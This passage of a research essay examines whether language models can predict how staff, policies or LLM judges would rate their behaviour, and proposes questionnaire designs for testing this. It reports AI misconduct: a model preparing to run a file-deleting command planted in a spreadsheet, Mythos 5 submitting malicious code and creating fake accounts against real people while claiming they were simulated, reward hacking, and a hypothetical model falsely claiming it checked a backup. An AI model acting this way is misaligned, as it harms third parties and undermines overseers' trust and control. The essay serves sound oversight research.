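Training on such questions improved the overall skill of three smaller models, but the improvement did not suggest that they had privileged access to themselves. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama itself did. However, one pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one task.

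#### Predicting a judge's score

Part of the training is close to having the model predict a rating. An auditor, itself a language model, held long conversations with the model under test on themes such as self-preservation. Another model then changed something partway through, the conversation resumed from that point, and an LLM judge scored the behaviour from 1 to 10. The model had to predict the score after the change without seeing the original or the changed conversation.

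To predict the judge's score well, a model needs to know what it would do and how the judge would score it. Training on this task alone improved GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B on the neutral questions but made Qwen3-8B worse at them. The gains suggest that the two models that improved learned something about their own behaviour, or about how models behave in general. A single predicted score can't show how much they learned about the judge. Testing that would also have required asking the models to score other models' conversations as the judge would.

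In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave three small models 100 scenarios each and told them that an auditor would evaluate their behaviour. They asked each model what it was unsure about, what it might miss, and what would push it into doing something it shouldn't, but not what score the auditor or the judge would give. Another LLM judge later checked whether at least one predicted failure had happened. The rate was 0.56 for Llama, 0.52 for Qwen and 0.53 for GPT-OSS before any training in self-prediction, and between 0.44 and 0.63 after various kinds of training.

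About half sounds respectable, but several features of the experiment make the number hard to interpret:

- The auditor read the predictions before it began, and in most cases used them to design its attacks. A model that named its weak spot was more likely to have someone press on it.
- The answers often listed many possible failures, and one hit was enough.
- The judge had instructions to leave the item blank when nothing concerning happened, but in at least one such case it entered a zero, which would pull the rate down.
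- "Something you shouldn't" leaves the standard for the model to fill in.

### AIs that don't foresee their own misbehaviour

Being wrong about $B$ matters most when the behaviour is very bad. The essay that gives the 4.5% guess calls an AI "unknowingly misaligned" if its human overseers are more confident than it is about its future egregious behaviour and the goals behind it. "Misaligned" here means that the AI pursues goals fairly coherently across situations and behaves egregiously in some of them. For example, an AI might work as a helpful assistant until people hand safety research over to it entirely, and then try to take over. The assistant might not be able to predict this, since it has never been in that position, while its overseers might have found it out by staging the situation.

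In this case the AI knows the overseer's standard but not its own behaviour. In a footnote, the author calls AIs that are mainly unsure what their developers want pretty unlikely, since current models seem to understand this reasonably well and near-future ones are unlikely to miss that developers don't want to be sabotaged or violently disempowered. That argument seems right for sabotage but is weaker for small matters, such as whether to ask before deleting a file. The mistakes o3 made about what users wanted show that a capable model can get the standard wrong in ordinary work.

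The 4.5% is a product of three guesses. The author gives 25% for an AI that is poor at introspection, 30% for one that has not reflected on its own goals well enough to work them out, and 60% for overseers whose research into those goals has got further than the AI's own:

$$0.25 \times 0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.045$$

Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier ones. An AI that is poor at introspection is probably poor at reflection too, so if the 30% is an estimate for misaligned AIs in general, the product is too low. The author also expects a higher figure for weaker AIs.

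One reader questioned the requirement that the AI be coherent across situations. If a model can slip into different characters over a long task, the character answering the questionnaire may know itself well but not know what the others would do. Without the coherence requirement, it is much more plausible that a model could be misaligned without knowing it. Experience might not correct this ignorance, since copies of a model don't necessarily share memories, so one copy may not learn of another's misconduct.

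### Models that learned to be harmful

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, deliberately made models worse and asked them about it. They used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful on unrelated subjects. They trained some copies of three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, and others on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then retrained the damaged copies on correct answers or secure code. With the three originals, this gave 15 models.

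To measure harmfulness, GPT-4.1 scored ten replies from each model to each of 320 provocative prompts, and only the worst were kept. For the self-ratings, the models were asked to place themselves on six pairs of words, including good or evil, harmless or harmful, and honest or dishonest. The questions took four forms. In one, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait.

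On a scale from 0 to 1, the models rated their own misalignment at 0.04 on average before the bad training, 0.53 after it and 0.19 after the repair. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between self-assessed and measured harmfulness was 0.79. This is far higher than any correlation Blandfort and Pawar found for single models across situations, but it is a much easier test, because it mostly requires deliberately damaged models to rate themselves worse than undamaged ones.

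The averages for the damaged and repaired models contain a warning that the 0.79 hides.

| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct, trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure, code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The two columns use different measures, so a gap between them within a row is weak evidence. But the repaired trivia models were slightly more harmful than the insecure-code models and rated themselves less than half as harmful. Retraining improved their self-descriptions much more than their behaviour. This mismatch appeared in the two smaller sizes, while the full-size GPT-4.1 recovered almost completely. A developer who retrained a small model and asked it whether it was now safe would have received a reassuring but wrong answer.

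Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the models recognise their own harmfulness. Another explanation builds on a hypothesis they mention, that emergent misalignment works by bringing out an "evil persona". A model playing a villain gives villainous answers and, when asked, says that it is a villain. Both come from the role, so the model need not have consulted its behaviour. Their own reading of the correlations fits this quite well, since they take harmfulness, stated intentions and self-assessment to reflect one underlying state rather than to be independent signals.

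It may not matter for a crude alarm which account is correct, but it does matter for separating knowledge of behaviour from knowledge of the standard, because "evil" and "harmful" are verdicts on behaviour. The judge, GPT-4.1, was also the model from which all the judged models were derived, so they probably started with much the same idea of what "harmful" means. Neutral questions would help distinguish the accounts. A model that only plays the villain should overpredict all kinds of bad conduct, while a model that knows its habits should be able to say how often it writes insecure code and that it is otherwise polite. In earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues, models trained to write insecure code could later describe that habit, which is some evidence for real knowledge.

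### Changing what a model thinks its developers want

Models' knowledge of the overseer's standard has been studied less directly than their knowledge of their own behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) comes closest, although its aim was to find out whether a model that regards reward hacking as acceptable can learn to do it without becoming misaligned in other ways. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the scoring system, for instance by making a program exit before any of its tests can run.

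Researchers wrote about 56,000 artificial documents that present reward hacking as good because it helps developers find and patch holes in their training tasks, and trained Llama-3.3-70B on them. The documents changed what the model had read about developers but not what real developers thought, so a change in the model's predicted verdicts would be a change in $\hat g$ with $g$ fixed.

Jose and Stastny inserted a reward-hacking output from an earlier training run into the conversation as though the model had just written it, then asked six questions. Two asked how the model's developers would react if they saw the output and whether the model's creators would be proud of it. Others asked for the model's own view, such as whether the output reflected good AI behaviour. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for approval. The model that had read the documents gave more approving answers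 than the original.

They repeated the exercise with the same outputs labelled as another AI's work, and again the model that had read the documents was more approving. This nearly separates knowing the overseer's standard from knowing one's own behaviour, but the version about another AI replaces both questions about developers with others, including what had motivated the output. It therefore shows that the model is also lenient towards other AIs, but not whether it expects developers to be equally lenient with them. In addition, GPT-4o scored only how favourable an answer sounded, and no developer rated the outputs.

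A developer could complete the design with little extra work by keeping the developer question in both versions and having staff mark the outputs. Documents in which developers like something the model itself dislikes would also help. The documents in this study praised reward hacking in general, so they probably changed both the model's own opinion and its idea of the developers' opinion. A rise in both looks like projection.

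The model's later behaviour is a reason to be careful with stated standards. The new attitude held up when Jose and Stastny told the model that its training had included something false, and when another model argued against it over four turns. But when they then trained the model on coding tasks that it could cheat on, it learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Simply telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable, without using the documents, did prevent the wider misalignment.

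Jose and Stastny think the documents were too weak to override an older association between reward hacking and bad character, presumably learned from ordinary text. They tested only one model and one set of tasks. Still, a model's answer to "what would your developers think?" may come from recent training that has little influence on how the model develops. Asking for $\hat g$ yields the standard the model states, and a developer would want to see the same standard in its behaviour.

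### Condemning an action and taking it

Sometimes a model states the right standard, applies it to the case, and violates it anyway. Zeng and colleagues give an example from a version of GPT-OSS-20B that they had trained to predict its own behaviour. The auditor asked the model to process a spreadsheet of employees in which one person's "first name" was a command to delete a folder of important files. The auditor then claimed that the old system used to execute such entries. The model reasoned, "That is dangerous but asked. Do that." It wrote a script that would run the command, added a security warning, and was preparing to run the script when the conversation ended. The judge gave it 9 out of 10 for concerning behaviour.

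Before the audit, the same model had listed the pressures most likely to break it, including urgency and a story about fixing a fault, and the auditor used both. In a run where the auditor hadn't seen that list, the judge gave the model a 2. There was only one run of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a much more serious case in July 2026, when it asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious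 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attack did no real-world harm.

AISI's follow-up measured Mythos 5's behaviour and its judgement of that behaviour from the same starting point, a standard summary of what the model had done so far. In some runs the researchers let it carry on, and in others they asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful, The Indian Express reports. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The question didn't ask the model to predict what AISI or Anthropic would think, but it's hard to imagine a model calling an attack harmful to real people and still expecting its overseers to approve.

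The model's reasoning during the task differed from its answers to the direct question. As it attacked, it often argued on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate didn't fall. The model wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never the reverse. AISI describes this as motivated reasoning.

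Mythos 5 doesn't fit neatly into any of the four rows. Its standard looks sound, since it never argued that harming strangers was fine. It also knew what it was doing, in the sense that it could describe the attack. But its belief about the circumstances changed, and that belief determined whether the standard applied. A rating also depends on the circumstances, so a fuller formula would be $P = \hat g(\hat B, \hat C)$, where $C$ is the circumstances. Whatever Mythos 5 knew of its overseers' standard had little effect on what it did while it was working.

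Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this. Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the original transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They warn that such invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor, and advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

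## Which overseer, and how well the verdict is measured

The four models that deleted files in 20% of their sessions all got a 3, because their overseers applied one fixed rule. Real overseers are less consistent. "How would your overseer rate you?" can refer to four different verdicts, which may conflict for the same piece of work.

In another invented case, a user asks a model to free up space on a laptop. The model deletes a folder of old video exports without asking, then reports that it checked the backup first. Thirty staff members read the conversation and rate the model's care with files from 1 to 7. The developer's written policy requires the model to ask before deleting anything the user hasn't named. The laptop's logs, which the staff haven't seen, show that the model never opened the backup.

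| Verdict | How the developer gets it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's verdict now | Dana reads the conversation and marks it | 6 |
| Average of many raters | All thirty staff mark it | 5 |
| What the written policy implies | Someone applies the rule about asking first | 2 |
| Verdict with full information | Staff mark it again after reading the logs | 1 |

If the model predicts a 5, it matches the average exactly but is off by one point from Dana's verdict, three from the policy verdict and four from the informed verdict. So a developer has to choose a verdict before judging whether the prediction is right, and when asking for the prediction should tell the model who is marking and what they will see.

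The staff gave a 5 only because they believed what the model told them about the backup. A developer can therefore also ask the model what mark the staff would give after reading the logs. A model that answers 5 to the first question and 1 to the second has information about the session that the staff don't.

### Rules need someone to apply them

Different readers can draw different verdicts from the same rule, even though the policy's verdict looks like the most definite of the four. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as fairness and profit. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Their agreement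 was moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In one case, a model pushed back on a request. Gemini judged this compliant because the Model Spec lets a model object as a conscientious employee would. Claude judged it a violation because the user had only asked the model to transform some material, which the Model Spec allows. A model could know the whole Model Spec and still not know which verdict to expect.

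Sometimes no answer satisfies every rule in a policy. Where the answers of twelve leading models differed most, cases in which all five OpenAI models broke the Model Spec were 5 to 13 times more common. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these cases to contradictions or ambiguities in the document, such as a rule to assume good intentions that clashes with safety limits. A developer should leave such cases out of a test of whether the model can predict the policy's verdict, because the policy doesn't give one.

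Policies also change in response to opinion. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and revised it to address some of the disagreements. A model trained before such a revision could predict the old verdict perfectly and be wrong about the new one.

The informed verdict is the hardest to collect, and raters' ordinary marks may be a poor substitute for it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. A developer can estimate the difference on a sample by having staff mark, say, fifty sessions from the conversation alone, then mark them again with the logs and the user's later complaints. METR took a modest step in this direction when its staff reread the runs that Claude had flagged as cheating.

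### Self-ratings against people and judges

Developers usually collect the first two verdicts, from one rater or an average of several, and most evidence on models' self-ratings also uses them. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (2024), Zou, Wang and colleagues built 500 chatbots with different personalities, gave them personality questionnaires written for people, and had people talk to them. The chatbots' self-ratings correlated only weakly with how users saw them and with the overall quality of the conversations.

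The match could look worse than it is because the questionnaires describe human personality, and chatbots may not differ from each other in the ways people do.

Contreras tried to remove this problem by writing 300 new questions about things assistants do, such as hedging, refusing and adding unrequested detail. Of these, 240 were plain statements and 60 were scenarios. Each of the 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every question 30 times. Contreras then looked for statements whose scores rose and fell together, and found five traits, which rest on 100 of the statements:

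- Responsiveness: adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- Guardedness: refusing doubtful requests and playing safe.
- Boldness: being original, confident and opinionated.
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue.

To see how the models behaved, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each trait, and had all 25 models answer each one five times, which produced 2,500 samples. Three LLM judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored every sample on the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of the samples. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

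| Trait | Self-ratings and people | Self-ratings and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and judges largely agreed about which models had more of a trait, but the models' self-ratings matched neither. Noise in the self-ratings can't explain the mismatch. When Contreras scored the first 15 runs and the last 15 separately, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.965 or higher for every trait.

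People's ratings were much noisier, which limited the correlations that self-ratings could reach to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. Guardedness had the highest limit, so its correlation of −0.14 is the clearest failure. The correlation for verbosity reached 71% of its limit, but models that called themselves verbose hardly wrote more words (a correlation of 0.12).

With only 25 models, even verbosity's correlation of 0.40 can't be distinguished from zero. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of that size would take about 50 models. The estimate of the average is more precise, with a 95% range of −0.07 to 0.18.

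### How many people to ask

The reliabilities in the table are for whole models, each with a median of 37 ratings. A developer who wants to know whether a model can tell its good sessions from its bad ones needs reliable ratings of single sessions, which are harder to get. Contreras had about three people rate each reply. The reliability of their combined rating was 0.43 for guardedness and 0.18 for responsiveness, so even a perfect predictor would have correlated with the three-person average at only about 0.66 for guardedness and 0.42 for responsiveness.

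The formula for averaging repeated answers also works for raters. It implies a reliability of about 0.20 for a single rater judging guardedness and 0.07 for a single rater judging responsiveness. A developer would need about 16 raters per reply to reach 0.8 for guardedness and about 55 for responsiveness. Better instructions might reduce the number of raters needed, since Contreras's raters had only two practice items.

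This calculation treats every difference between raters as noise, which is correct only if the developer wants to predict the average. If Dana is the overseer, the model should account for her habit of marking generously. To measure how reliable her own marks are, the developer has to have her mark the same sessions again a few weeks later and compare the two sets.

### A view that models share with judges

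LLM judges cost less than these people, but Contreras's result for responsiveness suggests caution about replacing people with them. Models that called themselves responsive tended to get high marks from the judges (0.53) but not from people (0.18), even though the judges and people agreed fairly well (0.59).

Could one underlying quality produce all three correlations? Suppose a model's real responsiveness drives its self-rating, the judges' ratings and people's ratings, and that everything else in those ratings is unrelated noise. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$, each between 0 and 1, be the strength of that influence on the self-rating, the judges and the people respectively. Writing $S$, $J$ and $H$ for the three sets of ratings,

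$$r_{SJ} = ab, \qquad r_{JH} = bc, \qquad r_{SH} = ac$$

Multiplying the first two gives $ab^2c$, which can't exceed $ac$ because $b^2$ is at most 1. So

$$r_{SH} \ge r_{SJ}\,r_{JH}$$

Contreras puts the right-hand side of the single-common-factor bound at 0.32, and the observed correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings is 0.18. Taken at face value, this means that the self-ratings and the judges share something that people's ratings lack.

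Contreras calls the result suggestive, not established, because chance could have produced it. The shortfall is 0.14, with a 95% range from a shortfall of 0.36 to an excess of 0.07. A separate test found that self-ratings tracked the judges significantly more closely than they tracked people (p = 0.04), but it covered only one of five traits and would not be significant after correcting for testing all five. An earlier version of the analysis appeared to rule out a single common quality, but it had not reversed the scores of some statements, and fixing that error weakened the finding.

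Noise in people's ratings probably doesn't explain the shortfall. It shrinks the 0.18 and the 0.59 in the same proportion, so it can't push one below the bound set by the other, except by chance. It does explain part of the difference between 0.18 and 0.53, since correcting for it raises the 0.18 to 0.26.

When Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between the models' self-ratings and the judges' judgments rose to 0.67, so the judges do not seem to be rewarding superficial features that the models also mention. Contreras suspects that training has given models and judges the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

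If that is right, a model tested against an LLM judge can appear to know how it will be judged when it merely rates itself much as the judge does. If all 25 models had predicted their responsiveness marks by repeating their self-ratings, their accuracy would have been 0.53 against the LLM judges and 0.18 against people.

Controlling for the self-rating would detect models that copy it, but not predictions that contain more of the shared taste than the self-ratings do. Suppose the models' predictions correlate at 0.8 with their self-ratings, 0.60 with the judges' marks and 0.16 with people's marks. With Contreras's figures for the other correlations, the partial correlation is 0.35 against the judges and 0.03 against people. A developer who had only the judges' marks would report a fair amount of insight into overseers, even though the models had almost none into human overseers.

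Even if the judge is the overseer, because the developer trains on its marks, the 0.35 doesn't show that the models know anything about the judge. They may be giving their own opinion of the work as the judge's. To check, a developer can repeat the earlier test of the standard, in which a model predicts the judge's marks for other models' transcripts, and also have the model mark those transcripts itself. Only the transcripts where the model's own marks differ from the judge's can show whether the model knows the judge's standard.

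### More judges, and judges without names

Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. Another study it cites found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. Juries of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias, but Contreras's judges already came from three companies. If they share a bias, they will agree with each other even when their verdicts are unreliable.

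Labels saying who made a piece of work can bias a judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that various models had picked from a common pool, so that writing style couldn't reveal the author. The judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen them. Without labels, the preference for their own work disappeared. Developers should therefore remove the labels, but this won't correct for a judge that shares the model's taste.

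The judges' ratings also need to be checked against people's for each trait. Bavaresco (2025) compared 11 models' ratings with human ratings in 20 datasets and found that agreement depended on the property being rated, the expertise of the human raters, and whether a person or a model had written the text. In Contreras's study, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and people's ratings at 0.44. A model that predicted its verbosity ratings by counting its own words would therefore predict those judges' ratings very well but people's only moderately.

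Using models as observers raises the same difficulty. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, had 100 copies of GPT-4o each play a character with an assigned personality. Each copy talked with 15 observers playing its friends, relatives or colleagues, who then filled in a questionnaire about it. Self-ratings correlated with the assigned personality at 0.93 to 0.97, but this seems to come from the instructions and not from behaviour. One character, Ethan, was told to be very disagreeable and rated his own agreeableness at 1.7 out of 5. In conversation he was diffident but polite, and his observers rated him 3.0.

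Human ratings agreed more with the observers' ratings than with the self-ratings on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and slightly more with the self-ratings on the other two traits. For openness, the human ratings correlated at 0.48 with the observers' ratings and −0.25 with the self-ratings. But there were only 16 human raters, and a correlation of 0.5 from 16 cases is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.8.

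Huang and Hadfi also found that the benefit of adding observers levelled off at five to seven. They measured the benefit by the observers' agreement with the assigned personality and the self-ratings, not with human ratings. In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both the observer and the model being rated, so averaging the observers' ratings removes the quirks of individual conversations but not any bias GPT-4o has when rating itself.

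The observers' roles also affected their ratings. Colleagues rated the characters as slightly more conscientious than friends and relatives did, and relatives rated them as more agreeable than colleagues did. The same model played all the observers, so a developer who asks how "the overseer" would rate a model may get a different answer depending on the role the developer gives the overseer.

### Predicting a split verdict

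An average can hide an important disagreement. A session averages 4 if all ten staff give it a 4, but also if five give it a 1 and five give it a 7, in which case half of them think the model did something terrible.

Much of this disagreement has causes other than carelessness. According to *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), earlier analyses attribute most disagreement between people who label text to systematic causes, such as ambiguity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with people mostly on texts that people also disagree about, and that the 13 models it tested disagree with one another on those texts too. So when a model mispredicts a mark, a developer should check whether the staff agreed on it before counting the error against the model.

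A better question for such cases is how many of ten raters would give each mark. To score the answer, let $F_P(k)$ be the share of raters the model expects to give a mark of $k$ or lower, and $F_O(k)$ the share who actually do. On a 7-point scale the error is

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{6} \left| F_P(k) - F_O(k) \right|$$

$D$ is the average number of points by which the predicted marks would have to move to match the actual ones. Suppose the staff who split between 1 and 7 gave five 1s and five 7s. A model that predicts ten 4s gets the average right, but its $D$ is 3. A model that knows these overseers better might predict four 1s and six 7s, which gets the average wrong by 0.6 but gives a $D$ of only 0.6.

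*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a large test by a team led from Google, compared models' own advice with divided human opinion. It put 2,357 everyday dilemmas to 25 models and had ten people, from a pool of 550, choose between two courses of action in each. Every model answered each dilemma 20 times. Where people split about evenly, the models still mostly gave the same advice on more than 90% of tries. The prompt encouraged them to commit to one option, but they could still have varied their choice from one try to the next.

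Models' recommendations matched people's choices more often when people agreed more strongly with one another. But where 80% to 90% of people chose the same action, even leading models recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of cases. In one of these cases, a colleague was spreading lies about the user at work. Eight in ten people said to confront the colleague immediately, but Gemini 3 Flash recommended letting it go.

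These results show how models advise, which isn't the same as what they expect people to think. Gemini may know that most people would confront the colleague, even if its own advice differs. The Google team didn't ask the models to predict how people would split. There is some evidence that they would do badly, since *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites an investigation across several tasks which found that language models generally struggle to predict human disagreement. Those tasks were about labelling text, not about judging the model itself.

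The missing test will need more than ten raters per item. If staff as a whole are evenly divided over a session, a random sample of ten will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and a model that correctly predicted an even split would look wrong.

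## Questionnaire designs and what each one assumes

No single questionnaire can show that a model knows how its overseers would judge it, because the results of any design could have another explanation. Seven designs are worth knowing, and most developers would need at least two of them.

### All three ratings on the same statements

The developer asks the model about a statement such as "Asks before deleting files the user hasn't named" in two separate conversations. In one, the question is "How well does this describe you, from 1 to 7?" In the other, it is "How well would the staff who review your sessions say this describes you?" The staff then rate the model on the same statement and scale. With a couple of hundred statements, the developer can estimate the model's insight into the staff's judgments as the partial correlation between its predictions and their ratings, controlling for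 its self-ratings.

The model and the staff have to read each statement the same way. If the model counts announcing a deletion afterwards as asking, it will mispredict the staff even if it knows exactly what they like. The staff also need to have read enough sessions to judge every statement. Where they haven't, they will probably rate the model by what AI assistants are usually like, and a model can match them by doing the same. A model such as F, which rates itself exactly as the staff do, can't show insight here.

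### Predicting the mark for one session

A questionnaire can ask the model to predict the score for a single reply rather than rate its own habits. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad example, such as insecure code and risky financial advice, until the copies gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then asked each copy what score, from 1 to 5, "an independent safety evaluator" would give its replies to 350 questions. The model predicted the score before writing its reply in the blind version, and could read its reply first in the other. GPT-4o mini gave the actual scores.

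Only the blind version requires a model to know what it will do. Seeing the reply improved the predictions only modestly, which suggests that ignorance of their own behaviour was not these models' main problem. In both versions, the models expected harmless replies to score worse than they did and harmful replies to score better. Noisy predictions would produce the same pattern, because they sit nearer the middle of the scale than extreme scores do, and Weckauff and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They report average errors but not a correlation across replies, which would have shown whether the models could tell which replies the judge would dislike.

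In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) had a small model write answers and predict the scores GPT-5.4 would give each one on five qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity. Before any training for the task, the predictions were much closer to the judge's scores than random guesses would be. But closeness is a weak test, since a model that always predicts the judge's average will usually be close. Training on 160 examples cut the error by 0.25 to 0.66 points on a scale from 0 to 9, and the improvement held up with judges the model had never trained on. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has a general notion of quality. This is useful for automatic grading, but predictions that fit every judge equally well are poor evidence that the model knows how any particular judge scores.

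The model in that study gave one set of scores, which served as both its own opinion and its prediction of the staff's marks. A developer should ask for the two separately and check that the staff's marks vary between sessions, because otherwise there are no differences for the model to predict.

### Statements on which the model and the staff disagree

Suppose a model rates itself 6 on "Keeps answers short" and the staff give it a 3. If the model predicts the staff's rating by repeating its own, it will be wrong, so a correct prediction has to draw on something other than its self-rating. A developer can build a questionnaire from equal numbers of statements that both rate high, both rate low, only the model rates high, and only the staff rate high. The two sets of ratings are then roughly uncorrelated, so a model that only projects its self-view will have an accuracy of about zero. This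 design also removes most of the false insight caused by noisy self-ratings, because that error arises only when the model's self-view and the staff's ratings are correlated.

The developer must choose the statements with one batch of ratings and run the test with another. If half the variation in the measured gaps between model and staff is noise and the average gap is zero, a statement that showed a gap of 3 points in the first batch will show a gap of about 1.5 in the second. Agreement on the chosen statements may therefore be well above zero in the second batch, in which case the developer still needs the partial correlation.

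This method measures accuracy only on statements chosen for disagreement, so the result is a poor guide to the model's usual accuracy. A well-trained model may also disagree with its overseers too rarely to fill the four groups.

### Two overseers who disagree

Dana and her colleague Omar will both read a session. The model has to answer, "What mark will Dana give it for care with files, and what mark will Omar give it?" A model that projects its self-view onto its overseers will expect the same mark from both. The developer therefore correlates the predicted difference between Dana and Omar with the actual difference:

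$$r\big(P_{\text{Dana}} - P_{\text{Omar}},\; O_{\text{Dana}} - O_{\text{Omar}}\big)$$

Anything that affects both predictions equally cancels out, including the model's view of itself and what it knows about how people judge AI assistants in general. This test is demanding even for people, since the students in Kenny and DePaulo's studies expected much the same rating from everyone they met.

Differences between raters are noisy. If each rater's marks have a reliability of $\rho$ and the two sets correlate at $r$, the difference has a reliability of

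$$\frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.8 and $r$ at 0.6, the reliability is 0.5, and even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only 0.71. With $r$ at 0.2, the reliability rises to 0.75 and the maximum correlation to 0.87. The two overseers should therefore disagree with each other often, and each should be consistent in their own judgments.

Job titles can spoil the test because a model told that Dana works on security and Omar on product design may expect Dana to be stricter based on what it knows about their professions. It is safer to describe each overseer only through sessions they have already marked. Human raters and LLM judges could be another pair, since in Contreras's study the judges' ratings of verbosity followed word count much more closely than people's did.

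### A changed standard

The developer shows the model a finished session with one of two notices. One reads, "Staff now take off two marks for every file the assistant deletes without asking, including temporary files." The other reads, "Staff no longer mind when the assistant deletes temporary files without asking." The model rates the session itself and predicts the staff's mark. If the prediction changes with the notice and the self-rating doesn't, the prediction depends on what the model believes about the overseer. Correlations alone can't establish this when the model agrees with its staff about nearly everything.

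A model can pass by reading the notice carefully, so this design tests whether it can apply a given standard. It may pass without having known the real standard beforehand. Replacing the notice with ten marked sessions makes the test harder, because the model has to infer the standard. *Shallow Beliefs* instead changed the standard by training on artificial documents about what developers like.

The notice should change only the model's idea of the staff's standard, but it may have other effects. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it without being told to. A notice about strict staff could therefore make the model stricter with itself, or more careful in a later task. Using a finished session keeps the behaviour fixed, and asking for the self-rating under both notices shows whether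 the model's own opinion has moved. The staff must also mark the session under each rule, because otherwise the predictions can't be checked.

### Paired comparisons

A model that denies every fault on a rating scale has to choose one when asked, "Are the staff more likely to say that you delete files without asking, or that you claim to have run tests you didn't run?"

Asking models to compare two situations helped in Blandfort and Pawar's study when the models had only a description of each situation. Models' direct estimates of how often they would misbehave correlated with their behaviour at +0.04, while their judgements of which of two situations would make them misbehave more correlated at +0.22. On a test of misusing tools under pressure, models almost always denied they would misbehave when asked directly. The correlation there was zero for direct questions and +0.21 for paired comparisons.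 The gain disappeared when the models could read the exact test questions (+0.22 for pairs, +0.24 for direct questions). Blandfort and Pawar suspect that the paired answers mostly reflect knowledge of AI assistants in general.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested how well paired statements reduce flattering answers. Nine models each played 50 invented characters and filled in a personality questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction made the answers significantly more flattering in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead compared statements of nearly equal desirability, the shift was significant in only four combinations. The paired version recovered the characters' assigned personalities less well, but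 it used half as many answers, and most correlations stayed above 0.5. These models were faking on instruction, so the paired format may be less effective at reducing flattery that comes from training.

When the model is asked to predict an overseer's view, the developer should match the two statements on how desirable people find the traits in general. Matching them on the ratings this model gets would remove the difference the model is supposed to predict.

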